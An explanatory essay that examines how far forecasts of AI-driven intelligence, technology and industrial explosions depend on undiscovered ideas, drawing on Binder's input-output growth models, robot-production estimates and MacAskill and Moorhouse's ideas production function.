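# Technological overhangs and fast AI-driven progress: how much depends on ideas nobody has found yet

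## What a technological overhang is, and what "no undiscovered ideas" assumes

A technological overhang is a large gain that existing knowledge or resources make possible but that nobody has yet achieved. The concept matters for forecasts in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compresses decades of change into a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, whereas today's economy takes decades.

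If the rapid progress in these forecasts needs a large stock of unexploited possibilities, it is unclear why the many companies, governments and universities that would gain from those possibilities haven't already used them up. But without such a stock, it is hard to see where the speed would come from.

Much of the difficulty comes from using the word "overhang" for several different situations. The puzzle is serious in some of them and barely arises in others.

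### Five kinds of overhang

Suppose a restaurant's kitchen already has the ingredients for a dish that would be hugely popular, but no cook anywhere has thought of combining them. The dish is an undiscovered idea, meaning a technique that nobody has thought of but that people could find from what they know or can readily test. Undiscovered ideas are the hardest kind of overhang to measure because nobody can list them.

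A known but unexploited possibility is something people understand in principle but have not yet built or used at scale. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and calculated that liquid fuels could carry a rocket away from the Earth, while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached outer space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early when he proposed three satellites, fixed in the sky above the equator, to relay radio and telephone signals around most of the world. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successes, and failed proposals of the same sort are mostly forgotten. Tsiolkovsky's equation also left engineers to work out how to pump the fuel, cool the engine and steer the rocket, so a possibility that people understand in principle may still require many undiscovered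 ideas.

Idle resources awaiting a method are a different matter. The restaurant might own a freezer full of fish that nobody on the staff knows how to cook. Chess offers a real case. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the present-day chess program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 100-megahertz desktop processor from 1994. Machines good enough to match Deep Blue were therefore on sale three years before its victory, and what they lacked was the software. So an undiscovered idea was missing here too. The idle computers made that idea more valuable, but they did nothing to supply it. (Chess is also only one game. The post leaves open whether other AI problems behave the same way, and notes that chess programs built on neural networks cope worse with slow hardware.)

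An overhang can also consist of best practice that people have not yet adopted. For example, a restaurant might serve twice as many tables as its competitors because it chops its vegetables before the evening rush, which any of them could copy. Poorer countries achieve catch-up growth in the same way, by adopting techniques already in use elsewhere. Habit, regulation, or a lack of money or training can delay adoption for a long time.

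Finally, scarce labour may be the only thing holding back a known technique. The restaurant has empty tables, a spare stove and a full recipe book, but it turns customers away because it cannot hire a second cook. Binder thinks the whole economy is in roughly this position. Extra factories are of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them, and however cheap machines become, "you cannot manufacture new workers". He points out that operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines have been able to do skilled physical work under competent control for decades. That control is expensive as long as a person has to provide it.

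The puzzle of why gains go untouched is sharpest for undiscovered ideas and best practice, because somebody could collect those gains now. It hardly arises for scarce labour. Everyone can see that a restaurant has empty tables, but the restaurant still needs a cook to fill them. An overhang can be large, obvious and still unused if using it requires something that does not exist yet.

### Where "hardware overhang" comes from

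In writing about AI, "overhang" usually refers to computing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software, so many such systems would soon follow the first. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains that the name refers to the "stored" or "latent" potential that new software would release. It adds a "data overhang", an abundance of data that existing algorithms cannot use effectively.

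The exact origin of the term is uncertain. LessWrong's reference entry *Computing Overhang* existed by October 2012. It cites a survey chapter from the same year, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, but an editor copied that citation into the entry in 2020, so it doesn't establish that the term began there.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea a place in a general model of how fast AI might improve. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, states the model as an equation:

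Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people, or the system itself, put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so an overhang speeds up improvement by lowering recalcitrance. If cheap hardware is available, a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying it, and a machine that reads very fast can absorb what people have already written. But improvement also speeds up when optimization power rises, and that requires no overhang in hardware or data.

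One member of the reading group asked why a human-level AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The same objection applied to hardware, which developers would surely have bought earlier if it was cheap and useful. Another member suggested that the ability to use such resources might arrive in a jump, since weaker systems perhaps could not read at all, but conceded that the jump would then need an explanation. A further comment described the hardware and data overhangs as one-off events that developers had probably used up already, so the case for fast growth depended on a huge increase in optimization power. The objectors look right so far, at least about data, since developers trained language models on vast amounts of internet text well before those models could do a researcher's whole job.

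Other writers use the term differently. LessWrong defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The post *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests a definition based on whether developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, then recommends that people define the term each time or avoid it. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the term for hardware that becomes free when training ends and can then run many copies of the finished system. These definitions differ in how much they depend on undiscovered ideas. More efficient algorithms are new ideas, while a larger training run needs money and chips, and running more copies on hardware that developers already own needs no invention.

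### The three explosions

Forecasters use "explosion" for three processes that often appear together, and each draws on different kinds of overhang.

An intelligence explosion is rapid improvement in AI driven by AI systems doing AI research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case in which computing hardware stays constant and software progress alone speeds up AI. That case depends heavily on undiscovered ideas, because without more hardware, AI systems can improve only through better methods.

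According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, over many doublings. Otherwise the gains shrink and the loop dies out. The first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of its successors, the next might improve it only by a factor of 1.5, and later ones by less. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. As a sign of how much room for improvement remains, they note that language models seem to learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, measured by the computation a human brain has used by adulthood. This comparison is good evidence that more efficient learning is physically possible, but much weaker evidence that researchers, human or artificial, would find the method soon.

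A technology explosion is a large speed-up of invention across many fields, driven by AI research labour. It also needs undiscovered ideas, but it can draw on technologies that are known to be possible and that nobody has built yet. Nobody has a good measure of how much progress those technologies would allow. Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have barely considered how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

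An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, it follows from the technology explosion, which would deliver the better robots. In Binder's account, it requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and robots for the AGI to control, but no technology explosion or new production techniques.

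| Explosion | What grows | Overhang it draws on | Possible with no undiscovered ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The capability of AI systems | Undiscovered ideas in software; idle computing hardware | No, if hardware stays fixed; in part, if developers keep adding chips |
| Technology | The pace of invention in many fields | Undiscovered ideas; known but unexploited possibilities | Only while known possibilities last |
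| Industrial | Physical output | Known techniques held back by scarce labour; best practice can add to it | Yes in Binder's model, once AGI and suitable robots exist |

### Two meanings of "no undiscovered ideas"

The last column of the table is ambiguous because "no undiscovered ideas" may be an assumption in a model or a claim about the world.

In a model, "no undiscovered ideas" is the fixed-technology assumption that production keeps its present techniques and machines replace only the labour. Binder explicitly assumes "no additional new technologies" and works from 2017 data on what American industries bought from one another. He uses the assumption to show how much growth is available without invention. He expects it to fail within a few doublings of output, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would start to change how production works. He regards the result as conservative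 because it leaves out invention, though he acknowledges that the calculation also ignores the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run down.

The assumption applies only after AGI has arrived, which is where Binder's calculation begins. He does not think that current systems are close to AGI. He holds the methods of steelmaking and construction fixed, but this leaves open whether AGI itself will take an idea that nobody has had yet.

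The efficient-search claim is the claim about the world. It holds that people have already found most of the valuable ideas within reach, because so many of them profit from looking. But what researchers can reach depends on how many of them there are and on what their instruments can do, so even a thorough search by today's researchers need not exhaust what a far larger workforce could find. The claim also doesn't follow from the "fishing out" effect, in which keeping up the same rate of progress takes more research effort as progress accumulates. MacAskill and Moorhouse report this effect for virtually every field that anyone has studied, but valuable ideas can remain undiscovered even as they become harder to find.

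An analyst can leave undiscovered ideas out of a calculation without believing that none exist. Suppose she wants to estimate how fast a car industry without workers could expand. She uses today's assembly methods because only those have reliable figures. She may also be convinced that engineers have overlooked dozens of cheap improvements to those methods. Leaving those improvements out does not make her calculation wrong.

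A drug chemist might hold the opposite pair of views. He thinks rival firms have already tested every promising compound that labs can now test at a reasonable price, so he accepts the efficient-search claim for his field. But he would not forecast the industry by assuming its techniques will stay the same, because he expects new instruments and much more research labour to make it practical to test more compounds.

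The two claims therefore depend on different evidence. If an AI system found a valuable method that everybody had missed, that would be evidence against the efficient-search claim but would not affect Binder's arithmetic. A shortage that money could not relieve would weaken his growth estimate if builders of automated factories ran into one, but it would not tell us how many good ideas are left.

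### The four positions

Binder argues that fast growth needs no new ideas, because replacing scarce labour with machines is enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a large enough research effort will find many new ideas, even if each one is harder to find than the last. Sceptics of fast progress answer that the remaining ideas are too hard to find, or too few, for extra effort to make much difference.

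The fourth position is that a single large idea may still be missing, and that its discovery could change the pace abruptly. Bostrom allowed for something like this. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, recalcitrance could be very low if one last key insight arrived when much else was ready. The economist Robin Hanson took the contrary view in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and each invention building on the last.

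## Fast growth with today's techniques and no new ideas

Binder's position makes the fewest demands on invention, because the only limit it needs to remove is the shortage of workers.

Economists often treat output as depending on capital (machines and buildings), labour and ideas. As a contributor to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a magazine debate about AI and growth, points out, a country that doubled its inputs could set up an identical copy of each production process it already has, so its output should double too. Doubling the capital alone achieves much less. A textbook formula is

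Output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is labour. If K doubles while L stays the same, output rises by only 26%. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and adds another 26%. If K and L double together, output doubles, and A hasn't changed at all.

This is why economists expect growth in rich countries to depend on new ideas. When the workforce barely grows, improving A is the only way to keep output per person rising for long. Binder replies that this reasoning assumes workers cannot be manufactured.

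If machines could do everything that workers do, factories could produce labour too, and output would rise in proportion to the stock of machines. The economy would grow by 20% a year, compared with about 2% in rich countries now, if that stock were worth two years of output, half of all output went into new machines, and 5% of the stock wore out each year. It could continue to grow at that rate with the same technology for as long as its raw materials lasted.

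Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review this argument at length in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define explosive growth as annual world output more than 30% above its highest previous level. In *Explosive Growth from AI*, their summary for the research institute Epoch AI, they describe labour as probably the only key input that society cannot readily expand in line with the economy. A larger AI workforce would also do more research, which could make growth accelerate, but the rise from 2% to 20% in the example happens without any research.

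The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

The Industrial Revolution may be a precedent. *Explosive Growth from Substitution*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a statistical study of Britain that attributes much of the period's growth to the economy's declining dependence on land, whose supply was fixed. But Britain needed new machines to escape that limit, just as an economy would need AGI to escape the limit on labour.

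### The fastest an economy can copy itself

The textbook formula lumps all capital together, so it cannot show whether a country has enough machine tools to make the robots or enough power stations to run them. Binder therefore uses input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how many dollars of steel go into each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

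The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. An economy with two industries is enough to show how this works. One industry makes machines, including the robots that do all the work, and the other makes energy equipment. To produce one unit a year, each needs a certain stock of both goods already in place:

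| Stock needed | To make 1 machine a year | To make 1 unit of energy equipment a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Energy equipment | 0.3 | 0.5 |

These numbers are in years because each is a stock divided by an annual output. We assume that nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything.

Let B be the table of stocks and x the list of annual outputs. The industries need a stock of B × x to produce x. If everything grows at rate g, they must add g × B × x to that stock each year, and this addition uses up their whole output:

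x = g × B × x

So B has to turn the output mix x into a multiple of itself, and the multiple has to be 1/g. Mathematicians call such a multiple an eigenvalue. For this table, the eigenvalues are the solutions of

λ² − 1.1λ + 0.18 = 0

which are 0.9 and 0.2. The smaller one would require a negative output of one of the goods, so the answer is 0.9. Growth is then 1/0.9 = 1.11 a year, and output doubles in 0.693/1.11 years, or about 0.62 years.

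To check this, suppose the economy makes 4 machines and 3 units of energy equipment a year. To do so, it needs 3.6 machines (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3) and 2.7 units of energy equipment (0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) already in place. Adding 4 machines a year to a stock of 3.6, and 3 units of energy equipment a year to a stock of 2.7, makes both stocks grow at a rate of 1.11 a year, and neither good runs short.

The economy grows this fast only if it has the right mix of equipment. If it started with 3.6 machines and half the energy equipment it needed, at least a quarter of the machines would stand idle until it had built more energy equipment.

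Real economies also use up materials, such as the steel in a car, and have to replace equipment that wears out. Binder subtracts both from output, then computes how fast the remainder can expand capacity with existing techniques. In the example, if a tenth of all equipment wore out each year, growth would fall from 1.11 to 1.01.

### Doubling every year

Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling comes from applying this method to the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of those industries and shows how the growth rate falls as he adds costs one at a time. Each row of this table keeps the costs from the rows above it:

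| What Binder includes | Growth per year at today's operating hours (doubling time) | Growth per year with plants running day and night (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Doubled capital needs for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Average delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
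| Consumption of part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

"Roughly every year" is a fair description of the right-hand column only if people consume none of the output. An economy that kept today's operating hours and consumed about half of its output would take three years to double. Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output, before he allows for mining costs and delays, is 20 months, which seems to fit the upper rows of the table.

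An automated economy can grow this fast mainly because it can reinvest far more of its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be no workers to staff extra factories.

The robots themselves hardly slow growth. At $30 an hour, a robot that works almost nonstop does about $260,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $30,000 to build, it pays for itself in six weeks. Computing is harder to price. Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain. By that estimate, one server could replace more than a hundred workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

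He also tests a case in which robots cost ten times as much and need ten times as much computing. Output then doubles in 2.1 years at today's operating hours. But the plausible range of the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase is well short of the worst case. In a comment posted as djbinder, he accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, although he expects such costs to fall soon.

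Davidson and Hadshar (2025) separately reached a similar answer in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimating that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. Binder also repeated his free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries, and an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that most of the results are close to the one for the United States. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. All these estimates assume full automation, so they provide little evidence about whether it will happen.

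### Getting there from today's economy

No existing economy has the right mix of industries to grow this fast. Machinery makes up 1.1% of current American output but would make up about 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Metal production's share would have to rise elevenfold. Until a country has built those industries, it is like the two-sector economy with too little energy equipment.

To estimate how long this would take, Binder supposes that AGI arrives today and models the resulting investment boom across 71 sectors of the economy. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. He treats electricity as a guide to the whole economy because everything needs it and it is slow to expand. The industry is already large and power stations take a lot of capital, whereas machinery and metals start so small that they double within months.

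The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simpler model to show why the boom can start with little investment. In this model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into a self-copying robot sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Most of the growth comes from the robot sector reinvesting its own output, so a sector that starts much smaller needs only a few extra doublings to catch up.

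Raw materials limit growth more than robots do, and oil is the tightest limit. Building the capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder estimates that if the economy switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at roughly today's costs, it would take closer to two years than one to double in size.

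Binder's solar figures assume batteries that store four hours of electricity. One reader objected that this is "not nearly enough" for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The electrified case is therefore probably somewhat slower than his tables suggest, unless someone finds a cheaper way to store power.

### Old methods and new solar panels

Keeping today's techniques slows growth because firms chose them when labour was expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the automated economy switch techniques, but only to methods that firms use now or have used in the past.

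A company without human workers would save the cost of offices, canteens and a payroll department. It would also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is poor value if the economy doubles every year.

Binder also looks at tables going back to 1947. The maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then, because manufacturers replaced workers with equipment. He compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five and needs far more machinery. If robot labour costs almost nothing, the old mill is the better investment. Combining these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

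This result needs no undiscovered ideas, but it does rely on an overhang of old methods that firms abandoned for good reasons and that cheap labour would make worth using again. Binder is fairly sure about the offices and much less sure about the short-lived machines. It is also hard to know how well a 1940s steel mill would fit a modern supply chain, although he restricts the comparison to goods that have changed relatively little.

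Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If every piece of new equipment has to wait τ years before it starts work, the growth rate becomes the solution of

g = a × e^(−g × τ)

where a is the rate without any wait. In the two-sector economy, a six-month wait cuts growth from 1.11 to 0.76 a year. Now suppose better methods halve the stocks that each industry needs. Without the wait, growth would double to 2.22. With it, growth reaches only 1.21. Each further improvement in equipment gains less unless somebody also shortens the wait.

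In the fourth part of the series, Binder drops the fixed-technology assumption and asks how quickly an energy system could reproduce itself. The key quantity is the energy payback time, or how long a system takes to generate the energy that went into making it. For today's silicon panels, this is about a year. If the payback time is T, energy supply cannot grow faster than 1/T, because each panel has to generate as much energy as was used to make it before it can supply the energy to make another.

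Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help the panel survive decades outdoors. Binder, with help from the AI model Claude, designed a system that has to last only one year. The panels are thin plastic films that a machine rolls out over the ground and staples down. With overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. When he includes the factories and the time needed to build them, energy supply could double in about 16 days. Designs without storage or long power lines give broadly similar results. Even if materials spent twelve days in transit at every step, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

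Several parts of this system are not yet available at scale. The panels use two stacked layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Researchers have made these cells work well in the laboratory, but nobody yet manufactures them in anything like the quantities needed. The iron-air batteries depend on a catalyst that would need to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. If it failed, simpler catalysts would work a little less efficiently. The design also needs the same abundant robot labour as the rest of the series. These are mostly known but unexploited possibilities, although making a thin perovskite film last a year outdoors may well require new ideas.

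A doubling time of weeks applies only to energy. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could limit growth more than energy does. Even if energy were free, growth would still be limited by the supply of steel and machine tools.

### What the argument takes for granted

Nobody has invented AGI or capable robots yet. In the comment about computing costs, Binder says he assumes the research needed for both is already complete.

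He argues that the remaining gap is smaller for robots than for AI. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked a controller that could see and think. If building that controller requires an undiscovered idea, so does the fast growth he describes, even though the factories require no new ideas.

The series also argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. This seems right, but predicting fast growth from full automation also depends on a claim about technology, and the input-output tables are not evidence for it.

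Binder's answer to partial automation has a similar problem. Suppose people still have to do one task in twenty. He points out that the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. This is a strong reply if the freed workers can learn the work, but an accountant, for example, cannot quickly become a surgeon. Binder adds that by the time output had grown twentyfold, somebody would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks. That would be a new idea, so without invention his argument supports only about four doublings.

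#### Bottlenecks too small to see

Binder has no data on a mass-market robot industry, so he models one by blending the purchases of industries that make machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment. A shortage of one specialised robot part would not show up in that blend, because input-output tables average over whole industries.

The reducer is such a part. It is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force, and a humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Current reducer production would support only about 500,000 a year, even if every suitable reducer went into humanoids. Most other parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful.

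Factories could make more reducers, which don't require clean rooms or the extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think the world could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if suppliers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. Building those factories would take up much of the first year. Construction takes 6 to 9 months in China at best, and over two years in most Western countries.

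These figures leave out robots that build other robots, and they assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run everything. In Binder's transition model, about 20 million robots exist after four years if plants run day and night. The two estimates are fairly close, though one starts from factories and gears and the other from national accounts. The reducer shortage seems likely to cause a delay of a year or two.

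Denain and Rivière also looked at wartime production, where governments redirected whole industries towards known goods. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. So the output of a complicated machine can more than double in a year when cost is not a constraint. But the country achieved this by taking workers and car factories away from other uses, and a whole economy cannot grow that way.

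A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the output of the most advanced semiconductors every year would probably be the main obstacle, because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by investing more in them. He admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail and that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck. The commenter still doubted that extra spending could speed up production so much. The tables alone cannot settle the question, because an input that makes up a small share of total cost can still limit growth if nothing else can do the same job.

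#### Delay, regulation and choice

AI workers might spread slowly even if they worked well. Binder thinks this would only delay the growth, and that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But slow adoption could also stretch the growth out over decades. His simpler transition model answers this concern better, because investing only 0.1% of national income in the robot sector delays the first doubling by about seven years compared with investing 13%. Even if most firms ignored the new technology, a small automated sector would outgrow them.

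Regulation could slow growth more. According to the summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. His tables partly support this. If permits and slow construction delayed the use of each part of a building by two years on average, and equipment took three months to come into use, the economy would still double in about a year and a half with plants running day and night. The four-to-eight-month estimate is less secure because it assumes shorter delays that include no time for regulation.

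This argument doesn't cover a government that forbids robot factories outright. Binder thinks a ban would fail because the factories would move to a neighbouring state or country, which would soon be far richer and better armed. He imagines two countries of equal size, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the output.

Competition of this kind could overcome a good deal of reluctance. It is weaker evidence about how fast the whole world would grow, because governments can respond to a dangerous rival in other ways, including treaties, blockades and war.

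One reader of the series asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if output grew so fast. In the fastest-growing economy, hardly anyone would be, because its output is mostly machinery, metal and buildings for making more of the same. Another reader replied that factories can keep multiplying whether or not ordinary people want the product, for example in an arms race. The first reader agreed this was possible but couldn't see it as the normal extension of the present economy.

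Von Neumann's method gives the maximum growth rate, which an economy would reach only by putting growth ahead of everything else, and people may not want such an economy. A user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they warn that this prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

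#### More of the same goods

An economy that doubles its output with fixed technology gets twice as many houses, trucks and power stations, but no cure for Alzheimer's disease. In Binder's model, decades of economic growth can therefore happen in a few years, but not decades of technological progress.

Producing more with today's techniques would still be very valuable. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is between three and four doublings. Poorer countries could get much of this through existing techniques, as in catch-up growth, but with robots doing the work.

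Binder expects the fixed-technology assumption to fail within a few doublings, so it may not hold for that long. In his transition model, energy output grows eightfold in roughly five to eight years, depending on how many hours plants run.

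## Fast discovery through a vast increase in research effort

Finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease would take research, and research today depends on people. The world has roughly ten million researchers, and each one takes decades to raise and educate. If AI systems could do the same thinking, the supply of researchers would depend on chips and software, which grow much faster.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for a technology explosion on this difference. They do not predict any particular breakthrough.

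### The ideas production function

Their model is an equation that economists call an ideas production function:

Growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is again the level of technology, which economists measure as total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort, counted as a number of equally good researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

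The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is probably lower, because some of them would find the same answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast (100^0.75).

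The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given number of researchers can achieve by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3. Progress therefore slows unless research effort keeps growing.

If research effort grows at a steady rate g, technology eventually grows at a rate of λ × g / β. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year since 1930, so the model implies that technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A "century" of progress in this model means a hundred years at that rate, which would make technology about 3.5 times as productive.

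### A century in a decade

To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year. Research effort, S, must first increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to make S^0.75 ten times larger.

To sustain that speed, research effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas would also get harder to find ten times as fast. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by 29, so by the end of the decade it would be 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620 times its original level.

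An overnight jump of 21.5 times is unrealistic. If research effort grows smoothly instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it must roughly double every year, which makes about a thousandfold increase over the decade. The total is higher because the later years have to make up for a slow start. Solving the equation for effort that grows at a constant rate gives these figures:

| Growth in research effort per year | Increase over ten years | Years of ordinary progress in the decade |
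|---|---|---|
| 4% (as now) | 1.5 times | 10 |
| 40% | 29 times | 29 |
| 2 times | 1,000 times | 80 |
| 5 times | 10 million times | 280 |
| 25 times | 100 trillion times | 660 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse get slightly higher results, with 100 years of progress for annual doubling and more than 300 for fivefold growth. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in λ and β. The table also shows steeply diminishing returns, since ten thousand times more research effort increases progress only from 80 years' worth to 280.

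Even 80 years of progress would be startling. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 all arriving by 1935. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have taken place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

### Where the researchers would come from

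*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. The computing power available to run AI systems was rising about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a system of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, so each chip could do ten times as much work. In late 2022, processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with GPT-3.5 cost $20. By early 2025, a better model could do it for about $0.04.

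This growth makes little difference while AI contributes only a small part of the world's research, but it starts to dominate once AI systems can collectively do as much of the thinking in research as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and the decade of rapid progress they describe begins then.

For the years after that, they describe a conservative scenario. Shortages of electricity stop developers from training larger models, and AI does not accelerate its own development. Each year, the computing power for running AI still doubles and software becomes 2.5 times as efficient. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. (The paper later gives the conservative figure as ten billion, but its components multiply to ten million.) In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year.

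Even the conservative scenario depends on undiscovered ideas in software, because efficiency would have to improve about 10,000-fold in ten years. Without any such improvement, research effort would only double each year as developers added chips. According to the table, that would still produce about 80 years of progress in a decade under the simple model, provided that the AI researchers can find new ideas in other fields.

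### A supply of ideas that never runs out

The equation has no term for the number of ideas left to find. It assumes that more research effort always finds more ideas, though the effort needed keeps rising along the curve Bloom and his colleagues fitted to data from 1930 to 2015. Because of this assumption, the argument depends on undiscovered ideas.

A vast increase in research effort could lead to fast discovery even if nobody has overlooked a profitable project. Suppose a drug would cost $10 billion to discover and would earn $1 billion. No sensible company would look for it today, so the drug industry could be searching efficiently and still not have found it. If research became a hundred times cheaper, the drug would cost $100 million to discover and somebody would look for it.

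In the model, A is an average over the whole economy, so it can rise through thousands of modest improvements to batteries, crops and software, without one enormous discovery. Some of those improvements would come from known possibilities that engineers have never had time to work out.

At the baseline rate, technology became about three times as productive over the 85 years that Bloom and his colleagues studied, while research effort rose roughly 20-fold. Another century of progress would multiply technology by 3.5, only slightly more than the growth already observed. Three centuries would multiply it by more than 40, and nobody has evidence about how hard ideas are to find at that level. A century of progress in a decade is therefore a much safer prediction than three centuries, even though the same equation produces both. Both involve an increase in research effort far outside historical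 experience. β already accounts for the measured fall in research productivity, but it could rise if some fields are close to running out of discoveries.

λ may also be different for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication among researchers to a decline in average ability as more people enter the profession. Extra copies of an AI system would be as able as the first, so λ could be closer to 1. But copies of one system may all make the same mistakes. A tenfold speed-up would initially take ten times the research effort if λ were 1, and a hundred times if it were 0.5.

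### Experiments, equipment and waiting

Research also requires experiments, which more thinking may not speed up. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a research process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does the summarising, someone still has to do the pipetting before there can be another paper.

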